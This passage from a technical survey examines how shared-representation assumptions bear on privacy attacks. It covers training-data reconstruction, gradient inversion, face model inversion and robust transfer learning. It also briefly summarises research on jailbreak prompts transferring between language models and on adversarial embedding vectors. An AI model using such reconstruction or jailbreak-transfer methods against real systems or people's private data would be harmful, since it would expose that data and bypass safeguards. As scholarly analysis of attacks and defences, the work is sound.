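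The substitutes came from either CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes. Balle and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, found a "negligible difference", and concluded that the attack does not depend on knowing the right distribution. They show this result only as a plot. With CIFAR-10 substitutes, the mean squared error per pixel was 0.0049, compared with 0.0291 for the most similar image the attacker already had. One run with CIFAR-100 substitutes reached 0.0039, but it also used 50,000 known training images instead of 5,000, so it doesn't isolate the effect of changing the substitutes.

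This attacker is unusually strong. It knew any randomness used in training, so the missing image was the only unknown that affected the weights. When Balle and colleagues withheld the initial weights, the error rose to 0.0931, more than three times the error of the most similar known image.

For some simpler models, the same attacker needs no auxiliary data at all. Take logistic regression with an intercept and no penalty on the weights, and let rᵢ be the predicted probability minus the label for record i. At the optimum, the rᵢ sum to zero over the training set, and so do the products rᵢxᵢ. The missing record has to make up the difference in both sums, which gives

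$$x=\frac{\sum_i r_i x_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

where the sums run over the known records. If these are 2 and 5, with r equal to 0.3 and −0.1, the missing record is (0.6 − 0.5)/0.2 = 0.5. The calculation is the same whether the records are faces or blood tests. Where the observation pins down the record this firmly, mismatched auxiliary data can do little harm.

### The same two datasets with a weaker attacker

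Maciazek and Allison (2025), in *Vulnerability of Transfer-Learned Neural Networks to Data Reconstruction Attacks in Small-Data Regime*, gave the attacker much less information. Their attacker knows the training procedure, the number of training images and the distribution they come from, but does not know any of the images or the initial weights. The target is a network pretrained on CIFAR-100. They replaced its last layer and trained the new one on ten CIFAR-10 images, one per class. They trained the reconstructor on 2.56 million classifiers of this kind, and it takes the class of the image to be reconstructed as an extra input.

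A reconstruction counts as a success if it is close enough to one of the training images. The threshold is the average distance between an image and its nearest neighbour in the dataset, which for CIFAR-10 allows a typical pixel error of about 18% of the full range. Lucky guesses can pass this test, especially when the training set is large. If one picture is within the threshold of 5% of all images, an attacker who always returns that picture will pass the test on 87% of training sets of 40 images. Maciazek and Allison therefore also estimate a false-positive rate, which is how often a reconstruction matches an image from an unrelated training set.

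A reconstructor trained on CIFAR-10 had a true-positive rate of 38.8% and a false-positive rate of 6.3%. One trained on CIFAR-100 had rates of 17.1% and 4.4%. The difference between the two rates thus fell by about 60%, from 32.5 to 12.7 percentage points.

The right baseline for the 17.1% rate is 38.8%, because both come from the same kind of classifier, number of training images, type of reconstructor and threshold. The paper also gives a matched-data rate of 21.7%, but at a stricter threshold, chosen to hold false positives at 1%, and there is no equivalent figure for CIFAR-100. Comparing 17.1% with 21.7% would make the loss look much too small.

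Even the right baseline doesn't isolate the effect of changing the images. The CIFAR-100 images didn't fit naturally into the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Maciazek and Allison gave them random class labels. As a result, unlike the matched version, the reconstructor couldn't learn what a typical ship looks like. The target network had also been pretrained on CIFAR-100, so the auxiliary dataset had already shaped the features under attack. It isn't clear whether that made the shift easier or harder to overcome.

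Both experiments use the same pair of datasets, so what CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have in common can't explain why the mismatch cost almost nothing in one and so much in the other. The observation is a more likely reason. In the second experiment there are ten unknown images and unknown initial weights. The retrained layer also depends on the images only through the frozen features. If those features discard the background of a photograph, the background in the reconstruction has to come from whatever the reconstructor has learned about photographs in general. (The two measures of success differ as well. A small rise in average error can push many reconstructions past a threshold.)

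### Leaked gradients

*Gradient Inversion Transcript* (Chen and Liu, 2025) tested three attacks on the kind of gradients that devices share in federated learning. GIAS, by Jeon and colleagues, is a generator-based attack. Learning to Invert (LTI) trains an ordinary network to turn gradients directly into images. Chen and Liu's own method, GIT, does the same with a network whose structure mirrors how the target model computes gradients.

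They tried two kinds of shift. In the first, auxiliary and private images come from the same dataset but only partly from the same classes. In the second, the auxiliary images come from FER, a large collection of facial expressions, and the private ones from JAFFE, a set of photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions. The mean squared errors per pixel were:

| Private images | Auxiliary images | GIAS | LTI | GIT |
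|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.012 or 0.027 | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10, classes 3–10 | CIFAR-10, classes 1–8 | 0.065 | 0.029 | 0.020 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet | – | 0.043 | 0.039 |
| ImageNet, classes 48–100 | ImageNet, classes 1–53 | 0.061 | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| FER | FER | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| JAFFE | FER | 0.042 | 0.033 | 0.030 |

Only the face test was run together with its own baseline. The matched figures for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet come from other experiments in the paper, which used a different choice of classes, so the increases for those datasets are rough. For GIAS on CIFAR-10, the paper also reports two different matched values.

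On CIFAR-10, the error of LTI and GIT about doubled, even though the attacker had examples of six of the eight private classes. Chen and Liu don't report errors by class. If GIT's error on those six classes stayed at 0.010 and all eight classes were equally common, its average error on the other two would have to be 0.050 for the overall error to be 0.020. Missing two classes raised GIT's error about as much as cutting the number of auxiliary images from 10,000 to 2,000 did in another of their tests, where the data were matched and the error rose to 0.021.

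The ImageNet attacker had seen only 6 of the 53 private classes, but the error of LTI and GIT rose by just 10 to 14%. The attack was already poor with matched data, with a typical pixel error of about 20% of the full range, so a worse prior had little room to increase the error. The small rise therefore doesn't mean that ImageNet classes have more in common.

For faces, the error rose by about two-thirds for LTI and GIT and roughly doubled for GIAS. Part of the increase may come from the difference in resolution between the two datasets. The drop in performance also depends on the measure. By the perceptual measure LPIPS, GIT did almost as well on JAFFE (0.346) as on FER (0.341), while GIAS worsened from 0.417 on FER to 0.513 on JAFFE.

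Chen and Liu attribute GIT's robustness to its structure, which they say lets it learn about the target model instead of the auxiliary images. GIT had the lowest pixel error in every test, but its error grew by about the same factor as LTI's on both CIFAR-10 and faces. The structure therefore seems to make the attack more accurate overall rather than less sensitive to a shift. The contrast with GIAS is easier to explain, because GIAS relies on a generator that has learned what the auxiliary images look like, and coverage error matters most for that component.

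### Handwriting, layer by layer

The clearest evidence that the observation matters comes from tests in which the attacker sees different layers of one network. In collaborative inference, a device runs the first layers of a network on a private image and sends the result to a server, which runs the rest. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, trained networks to turn this intermediate result back into the image. One target was VGG19, an image classifier, trained on the MNIST digits. The attack learned from other MNIST digits, from the handwritten letters of EMNIST or from the Japanese characters of KMNIST. Errors on the private digits, in thousandths, were:

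| Layer the attacker sees | MNIST | EMNIST | KMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| 26 | 1.03 | 1.31 | 1.19 |
| 39 | 4.06 | 7.51 | 8.49 |
| 43 | 6.32 | 17.48 | 21.12 |
| 52 | 29.40 | 56.16 | 60.26 |

At layer 17, an attack trained on Japanese characters (KMNIST) reconstructs digits (MNIST) almost as well as one trained on digits. At layer 43, its error is 3.3 times as large. At layer 52, the ratio falls to about 2 because the attack trained on digits also does badly there. Of the two mismatched datasets, KMNIST works better in the early layers and EMNIST in the later ones. EMNIST's advantage may come partly from its size. When the target was a classifier of Japanese characters, EMNIST's larger sample helped the attack, but MNIST did better when the sample sizes were equal.

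In that second experiment, reconstructions from the earlier layers were accurate with all three auxiliary datasets. Reconstructions from the deeper layers looked more like the auxiliary data. An attack trained on digits tended to turn Japanese characters into something like a 0, and one trained on letters produced shapes like a D.

Liu and colleagues argue that the error rises because the layer's representation changes from a description of the particular image to little more than its class, not because of depth as such. They locate this change by measuring how far the representations of a class spread around their average. The spread drops sharply at the transition. In a 152-layer network with skip connections, attacked on CIFAR-10 with matched auxiliary data, the error stayed at about 0.018 from block 25 to block 48 and jumped to 0.055 at block 49. In a small vision transformer, which keeps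 a separate representation of every patch of the image, the attack still worked on the last of six layers.

This pattern resembles the basic bound on attack error, which multiplies the coverage error by a factor that grows as the forward map's separation constant γ shrinks. Early layers keep different images well apart, so a poor prior does little damage. Later layers map many images to almost the same numbers, so the choice between them depends on the prior. The bound doesn't apply to these attacks, though, because they compute an image directly instead of searching a generator for the best match.

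Noise, like a deep layer, removes information that the prior then has to supply. When Balle and colleagues trained the target classifier with strong differential privacy, their reconstructor produced realistic digits that were "wildly incorrect". Schwethelm and colleagues found that diffusion priors depend strongly on matching training images, which fits the same pattern because their attack also starts from a noisy observation.

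### When a success is not a success

All the results so far compare a reconstruction with the true image. Model inversion, the most common kind of attack on face-recognition models, has no single true image to compare with. The attacker picks a person the classifier can recognise and searches a generator's outputs for a face that the classifier labels as that person. Researchers usually count the attack as a success if a second classifier, trained on the same private photographs for the same task, also labels the face as that person.

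Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that many of the reconstructions that a second classifier counts as successes look nothing like the person. The attack searches for any image that the first classifier accepts, including images that exploit its quirks. A second classifier trained on the same data for the same task is likely to share many of those quirks. Ho and colleagues instead gave each reconstruction to Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose model from Google, alongside four real photographs and asked whether they showed the same person.

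To test their explanation, they took reconstructions that did not show the right person and passed them to the usual second classifier. In one set-up, it accepted 89% of them, but only 0.9% of ordinary photographs of strangers, each paired with a randomly chosen name. This comparison probably overstates the role of quirks, because a failed reconstruction may still have a few of the person's features, while a random stranger usually has none. Strangers chosen for their resemblance to the person would have been a stricter control.

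Some of the 27 set-ups that they re-examined differ only in the data behind the generator, so they show how the choice of judge affects cross-dataset results. FFHQ contains photographs, like CelebA, whereas MetFaces consists of faces from works of art. The last column, calculated from the published rates, gives the share of claimed successes that Gemini rejected:

| Private faces | Generator trained on | Success, usual judge | Success, Gemini | Claimed successes rejected |
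|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CelebA | 98.7% | 73.7% | 26% |
| CelebA | FFHQ | 88.7% | 48.5% | 51% |
| FaceScrub | FFHQ | 95.9% | 34.5% | 65% |
| FaceScrub | MetFaces | 72.5% | 1.6% | 98% |

Even with a generator trained on paintings and sculptures, an attacker recovers nearly three-quarters of the identities in a photographic dataset by the usual measure, but only 1.6% when Gemini judges whether each reconstruction shows the right person. Gemini wrongly matches 4.4% of pairs of real photographs that show different people, so 1.6% can't be distinguished from zero.

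The judges differ less when the shift is less extreme, but the usual judge still mostly shows the smaller drop in success. In seven comparisons with CelebA as the private dataset, replacing a CelebA generator with an FFHQ one lowered the success rate by an average of 22 percentage points according to the usual judge and 30 according to Gemini. In one of the seven, the usual judge showed the larger drop. Some of the usual judge's errors count against the attacker, because it also rejects more genuine matches when the images come from an unfamiliar generator. For the attack in the first two rows of the table, it wrongly rejected 1.5% of genuine matches with the CelebA generator and 11.1% with the FFHQ one.

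Ho and colleagues report that the usual judge has false-positive rates of up to 99%, meaning that it accepts up to 99% of bad reconstructions. In the set-up with the 99% rate, 26% of claimed successes are bad, as the first row shows. The false-positive rates also treat Gemini's answers as the truth. Measured against human judgements, the usual judge's false-positive rate was 43.7% and Gemini's was 15.1%. In another check, on 215 reconstructions where at least three of four people agreed, Gemini accepted 23% of those that people had rejected. Gemini is clearly the better judge, but the true rates of false success are probably lower than the 99% figure suggests.

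The critique weakens any claim that model inversion still works with a different generator if the only evidence is that a second classifier accepts the reconstructions. It matters less when the private class is broad. For a classifier of dog breeds, with a generator trained on a different set of animal pictures, the two judges' scores were 82% and 75%, presumably because matching a breed is easier than matching a person. The critique doesn't apply to the results on CIFAR, leaked gradients or handwriting, because those experiments measured the distance to the true image.

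### Which datasets plausibly share factors?

A common generator is at least believable for most of these pairs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both contain small colour photographs of animals, vehicles and other everyday things, and they could share factors such as lighting, texture and viewpoint. Digits, letters and Japanese characters are all made of pen strokes. Two collections of face photographs could share face shape, pose and expression, even if beards or glasses are much rarer in one of them. Paintings and photographs of faces, the pair for which the attack collapsed, probably share geometry but not the fine detail people use to recognise an individual.

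Within each study, error was generally larger when the datasets matched less well, as expected if coverage matters. Matched digits worked better than letters and Japanese characters at every layer, CelebA generators worked better than FFHQ generators on CelebA faces, and FFHQ worked better than MetFaces on photographs. Comparing the size of this effect between studies is much less informative because the attacks observe different things and the studies measure success differently, as the two CIFAR experiments show.

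These studies vary the auxiliary data and record how the attack's results change, but none measures the common-representation assumption directly. None reports a generator's coverage error on the private images or tests whether the two datasets have the same underlying factors. The effect of coverage therefore can't be separated from the effects of sample size, resolution, class labels and the difficulty of the search.

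Low attack error across datasets is not evidence that the datasets share factors. At layer 17 in the handwriting test, the attacker receives 65,536 numbers for a 64 × 64 pixel image, or 16 per pixel. With that much input, a network could learn to undo the first layers for nearly any image. It would then reconstruct digits after training on Japanese characters even if the two had no short list of factors in common. A more informative test would use a generator with a short latent vector, measure its coverage error on several private datasets, and check whether attack error rises with coverage error while the forward map stays the same.

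### Attacks that need no matching data

Researchers still treat the need for similar data as a limitation. Bouros and Liavas (November 2026) wrote in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that gradient attacks based on generative models typically need data from the same distribution as the private data or one "sufficiently close", and that an attacker may not have such data. They mention two newer methods that tolerate more mismatch. One adjusts the generator's intermediate features, and the other uses a small auxiliary dataset to detect implausible images. They think these methods relax the requirement but do not remove it. They were interpreting earlier work and did not test these claims.

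Their own attack takes its prior knowledge from the gradient instead. Consider a network whose first layer is fully connected, so that every unit j receives the whole record. For a batch of B records x₁, …, x_B, the gradient of the unit's weights is a weighted sum of the records, and the gradient of its bias is the sum of the same weights δᵢⱼ. Dividing one by the other gives

$$u_j=\frac{\sum_i\delta_{ij}x_i}{\sum_i\delta_{ij}},$$

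a combination of the records whose coefficients add up to 1. This is the same kind of ratio that recovered the missing record in logistic regression. With one record in the batch, u_j is the record itself. With two, it lies on the straight line through both. With B records and enough active units, these points generally determine a flat surface of at most B − 1 dimensions that contains the whole batch.

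In effect, the attacker obtains a linear generator with zero coverage error on the private records, without auxiliary data or the assumption that another dataset shares their representation. The attacker must still find the records on the surface of the generator's possible outputs, which gets harder as the batch grows. Bouros and Liavas do this by matching the rest of the gradient. Added noise makes the surface less accurate. In convolutional networks, the fully connected layers usually come last, so the surface contains features of the images instead of the images themselves. Bouros and Liavas report substantial improvements over the attacks they compared with, but only in certain settings.

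## What does a shared representation guarantee about errors on adversarially altered inputs?

The common-representation assumption also supports bounds on robust error. Let A(x) be the set of allowed alterations of an input x, for instance all images in which no pixel differs from x by more than 1% of its range. The adversarial loss is the largest loss over A(x), and the robust error is the average adversarial loss. In transfer learning, the goal is low robust error on a target task with only n₂ examples.

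Ordinary training on photographs with black backgrounds can't distinguish the feature a from a + 10b, as the first section showed. Adversarial training, which minimises the adversarial loss, can distinguish them if the allowed alterations include a brighter background. It then favours a, even though no source photograph has a bright background.

### The 2024 theorems

Watkins and colleagues analyse the usual two-stage method, but with adversarial training in both stages. The learner first fits the representation and the source heads to altered source examples, then fits the new head to altered target examples.

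The assumptions of the ordinary theory still apply, including that all tasks share the same input distribution and that the source tasks are diverse, but diversity is now defined using the adversarial loss. The outputs of the heads and feature maps must also change at most in proportion to changes in their inputs, and the alterations must be bounded and produce valid inputs.

For a bounded Lipschitz loss, the excess robust error on the target is then at most of order

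$$\frac1\nu\sqrt{\frac{d\,\big(C(H)+T\,C(F)\big)}{n_1T}}+\sqrt{\frac{k\,C(F)}{n_2}}+\varepsilon,$$

up to logarithms. Without the factors d and k under the square roots, this is the bound of Tripuraneni and colleagues for ordinary error. The attack multiplies the source term by about √d and the target term by about √k. To keep the same guarantee with d = 1000 and k = 10, the learner needs about 1000 times as much source data but only 10 times as much target data. That is a favourable split when target data are scarce.

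The bound is still far from practical. In the earlier logistic regression calculation, these factors raise the ordinary bound from about 7.9, which was already uninformative, to about 240.

A second theorem covers losses that are nonnegative and smooth, meaning that their slope changes gradually. Let L_src and L_tar be the robust errors of the true predictors on the source and target tasks, and let S = d(C(H) + T C(F))/(n₁T). The bound becomes

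$$\frac1\nu\Big(\sqrt{L_{\text{src}}\,S}+S\Big)+\sqrt{L_{\text{tar}}\,\frac{k\,C(F)}{n_2}}+\frac{k\,C(F)}{n_2}+\varepsilon.$$

If the true predictors make no errors even on altered inputs, the square roots disappear from the bound. With k = 10 and C(F) = 10, about 1,000 target examples, instead of 10,000, are then enough to reduce the target part of the bound to 0.1, ignoring constants.

Both theorems bound how much the learned model's robust error can exceed that of the true head on the true representation. If that predictor has a large robust error, the learned model's may be equally large without violating either bound, so a shared representation alone doesn't guarantee a small robust error.

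### What changes in the proof

The argument relating source error to target error is the same as for unaltered inputs. The adversarial loss is harder to analyze because it takes a maximum over infinitely many altered versions of each training example.

Watkins and colleagues replace the possible altered versions of each input with a fine grid. Loss, heads and features all change gradually, so a predictor's loss between grid points is close to its loss at the nearest one. This turns the adversarial problem into an ordinary problem on a much larger, "inflated" dataset. With ten grid steps in each of 1000 directions, every photograph becomes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ photographs. The logarithm of that number is proportional to d, the number of directions, and the bound depends only on the square root of that logarithm and on slower-growing terms.

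The proof measures complexity at ever finer scales, and each scale needs a finer grid, so the dataset keeps growing during the calculation. Earlier work avoided this problem by assuming a particular model or growth rate. Watkins and colleagues instead use a 2006 inequality by Rudelson and Vershynin that bounds the richness of a set of functions almost independently of the number of points at which they are evaluated. This step requires altered inputs to be valid inputs, because otherwise the richness of the predictors would also depend on where the attacker can move the data.

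Each example includes its task's number as an extra coordinate that the attacker can't change, which turns T tasks into one. In the target stage the representation is frozen, so the head receives an altered input only as the k numbers the representation produces. The grid then needs k dimensions instead of d, which explains the smaller factor.

The factor √d may not always be necessary. Watkins and colleagues note that for linear classifiers with one choice of norms, an earlier bound is smaller by a factor of √d, though under somewhat different assumptions. Their own bound depends only logarithmically on the size of the allowed alterations, so the guarantee is hardly better for 1% alterations than for 10% alterations.

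### Robust features meet new inputs

The premise that all tasks have the same input distribution matters a great deal here. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, study a frozen representation h with a linear head W, however it was trained. They show that the gap between robust and ordinary loss is at most

$$C\,\|W\|\;\mathbb E\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\|h(x')-h(x)\|\Big],$$

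plus a sampling error if one estimates the average from data. C limits how fast the loss changes with the prediction. Suppose an alteration can move a photograph by at most 0.1 in any direction, the head has weight 2 and the loss is the absolute error. The feature a moves by at most 0.1, so the loss rises by at most 0.2. The feature a + 10b can move by about 1.0, and the loss can rise by about 2.

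The average in the formula, which Nern and colleagues call the adversarial sensitivity score, requires no labels. They computed it for a network adversarially trained on ImageNet, then trained linear heads on three other datasets:

| Target data | Sensitivity score | Accuracy | Accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (landscapes and buildings) | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% |
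| Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing) | 53.2 | 87% | 0% |

On ImageNet itself the score was 1.27. The features allow accurate predictions on all three datasets but lose almost all their robustness on two of them. Nern and colleagues think the likely cause is the shift from ImageNet photographs to tiny images enlarged to the same size. Features from a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-100, whose images are as small as CIFAR-10's, kept 42% accuracy on altered CIFAR-10 images and 56% on altered Fashion-MNIST images.

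The bound was loose, typically by a factor of ten or more. Of the Intel images, 85% withstood the attack, while a companion criterion that certifies individual images covered 56%.

Retraining the whole network changes the representation, so the original score no longer predicts the outcome. Retraining raised the ImageNet network's robust accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 0% to 63.5%, but lowered the CIFAR-100 network's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 42.2% to 3.9%.

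*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) reports that robustness on ImageNet correlates strongly with robustness after training a linear head on other data. This is compatible with the collapse in the table, because some networks can do consistently better than others even if all of them do badly. A learner also can't count on adding robustness later. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) finds that adversarial training on the target often transfers poorly when the pretrained network isn't robust, even for small alterations.

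### The 2021 explanation of better features

Before these theorems, researchers had noticed that adversarial training on source data can improve *ordinary* accuracy on the target. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, offered the first rigorous explanation. In their model, task t has labels y = ±1 and inputs

$$x=y\,Ba_t+\text{noise},$$

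where the d × k matrix B is the same for all tasks. The length of a_t measures how strong the task's signal is. The learner estimates one direction per task and then finds the k-dimensional subspace that best summarises these directions.

Their loss is so simple that one can work out what adversarial training does to it. Let μ̂ be the average of yx over a task's examples, and let r be the greatest length of an alteration. The learner picks coefficients β of length at most 1 to minimise

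$$-\beta^\top\hat\mu+r\,\|\beta\|.$$

If μ̂ is longer than r, the solution is the direction of μ̂, as in ordinary training. If it is shorter, the solution is β = 0 and the task contributes nothing. Adversarial training therefore filters out tasks with weak signals.

Adversarial training helps because it drops tasks with weak signals, which give poor estimates. Suppose d = 1000 and each task has 4000 examples, with noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The noise in μ̂ then has length about 0.5, so the estimated direction is off by about 27 degrees for a signal of length 1 and about 3 degrees for a signal of length 10. Ordinary training rescales both estimates to length 1 and weights them equally. When r is between the two signal strengths, adversarial training keeps only the accurate estimates, and the source part of the error bound falls by a factor of about 10.

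If the attacker may instead change every coordinate by up to r, adversarial training sets small coordinates of μ̂ to zero. When each task's signal uses only about s coordinates, this replaces √d in the source part of the bound with s, up to logarithms. For s = 10 and d = 1000, s is about a third of √d.

Without such structure, adversarial training can gain little over ordinary training. Deng and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that ordinary training is already within a factor of √k of the best possible rate for learning the subspace. Adversarial training can also do harm by discarding features that only weak tasks use, so they assume that the strong tasks alone cover all k directions. The advantage is over a method that gives every task equal weight. An ordinary method that gave more weight to tasks with strong signals would probably gain much of the same benefit.

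In their experiments, they trained networks on 10% of ImageNet and fitted a new last layer to the target data. Adversarial training on the source raised accuracy on unaltered images from 73.0% to 82.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.0% to 62.6% on CIFAR-100. The theorem also concerns the ordinary loss, with a target head fitted by ordinary training. It doesn't bound robust error on the target, although Watkins and colleagues describe it as a bound on adversarial transfer risk.

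### Robust predictions from unaltered target examples

The method of Watkins and colleagues still requires adversarial training on the target. In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves that this training is sometimes unnecessary. Kumano studies a simplified transformer that learns in context, meaning it reads N labelled examples of a new task and predicts the next label without changing its weights. It is pretrained on altered queries from T tasks, but the examples it reads are always unaltered.

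Inputs have the form x = yUa, where U is a random rotation that differs between tasks and a has the same Gaussian distribution in every task. As in the diffusion models of Yang and colleagues, the latent distribution stays fixed while the map from latent factors to inputs changes, so the tasks have no common feature map.

Let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of a. In the rotated coordinates, the best ordinary classifier weights the features by Σ⁻¹μ. The best robust classifier uses (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ grows with the allowed alteration. Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1, and another has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The ordinary classifier gives the second feature 20 times the weight of the first, because it is small but reliable. An alteration of length 0.28 can more than cancel it. The robust classifier for that length weights the two about equally:

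| Classifier | Error on unaltered inputs | Error on altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary | 1.3% | 60% |
| Best robust | 12% | 21% |

Kumano proves that adversarial pretraining brings a transformer with enough layers to within order 1/√T + 1/N of the best possible robust error on any new task in this family. With ordinary pretraining, a gap remains even with unlimited tasks and examples, unless all the features that carry signal have the same variance. The loss of ordinary accuracy also persists with unlimited data.

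Adversarial pretraining raised the accuracy of standard six-layer transformers on altered Caltech-256 images from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered it on unaltered ones from 78.0% to 74.6%. The image classes in these tests were absent from pretraining. The theorem assumes that μ and Σ are the same for every task, so its new tasks are closely related to the old ones.

### Do shared representations explain why one alteration fools many models?

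An input altered to cause errors in one model often causes errors in another model that the attacker never saw. A natural explanation is that the models have similar representations and therefore the same weaknesses.

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether attacks transfer more readily between similar models. They used 20 language models and prompts altered to get past the models' safeguards, and counted two models as similar if both placed the same harmless prompts close together. No pair with high similarity showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer. Training one model further to make it more similar to another also increased transfer, which suggests the link is more than a coincidence.

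The measure depends only on which prompts are neighbours. Rotating all of one model's internal vectors wouldn't change it, so the result doesn't show that the models use the same internal coordinates.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, October 2025) shows that two networks can respond identically to altered inputs but differently to altered representations. If one network has output w·h(x), a second can use the representation Q⁻¹h(x) and the head Qᵀw, where Q is any invertible matrix. The transformations cancel, so both networks give the same output for every input, including altered ones. But adding a vector δ directly to the representation changes the first output by w·δ and the second by w·Qδ, which can be completely different.

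For example, suppose the first network stores (a, b) and outputs the first entry, while the second stores (b, a) and outputs the second entry. Both output a, so widening the face in the photograph raises both outputs. Adding 1 to the first stored entry in each network raises the first network's output by 1 but doesn't change the second's.

If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, the δ that most damages the first network changes the second network's output by a fraction that averages zero and is typically about √(2/(πH)) in size, or 3.5% for H = 512. Half the time, the change is in the opposite direction.

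### The October 2025 experiments

Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single alteration that would make the networks classify all of them as another chosen class. They designed each alteration against one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on other networks. Some alterations changed the pixels, and others changed the internal values at one of four layers.

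Pixel alterations worked almost as well on new networks as on the networks they were designed for. Alterations to internal values worked on the original networks but mostly failed on new ones, even when more networks were used in the design or larger changes were allowed.

The exception was layer 1, where alterations sometimes carried over in part. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the networks' representations have diverged less there. At deeper layers, nothing in training forces two networks to store a feature in the same place. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections doesn't change a network's output.

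The limit on how much each value could be altered ranged from 0.25 to 1.0. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes this large can add features of the other class to the image, which any good classifier might recognise. Some of the transfer in pixel space may therefore come from real changes in content rather than a shared weakness.

In experiments on language models, Gupta and colleagues fed learned vectors directly into a model in place of words. Vectors designed for one model overwhelmingly failed on independently developed models with the same internal width, but transferred well among 13 fine-tuned versions of a single model. The average cosine similarity between internal vectors, which depends on the models' coordinates, was above 0.9 for any two of the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models. A measure of overall structure that ignores rotations was above 0.99 for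 the fine-tuned versions, but it also came close to 0.99 for some independent pairs, so similar structure was evidently not enough for the vectors to transfer.

Models tuned from the same public network are a practical case of aligned coordinates. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) examined 352 image models tuned from public networks. Attacks designed using only the public network were generally more effective than attacks designed using limited knowledge of the tuned model.

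Results for models that take both images and text are harder to interpret. Altered text transferred between these models, with success rates on new models from 0 to 100%, while earlier studies had found that altered images did not. Gupta and colleagues explain the difference by treating alterations to images as changes to the representation, because an adapter converts each image into vectors for the language model. But an image is also an input, so the explanation depends partly on whether altering one counts as changing the input or the representation. Alterations made just after the adapter did transfer, even though no two models had similar vectors at that point. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the language models, whose later layers realign the image representations.

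This is consistent with the common-representation assumption, which doesn't fix any coordinates. If h serves every task with linear heads, so does Q⁻¹h with the heads adjusted to match. Two models can therefore compute the same function of the input but represent it with different internal numbers. For this reason, Tripuraneni, Jin and Jordan measured the error in learned features by the angle between subspaces, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes.

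An altered input that fools one network may not fool another, even if the two agree on all ordinary data. In the proof by Gupta and colleagues, both networks give the same output on every possible input, so alterations transfer automatically. Suppose instead that one network uses a and the other uses a + 10b, where b is the brightness of the background. They agree on every photograph with a black background, but brightening the background would fool only the second.
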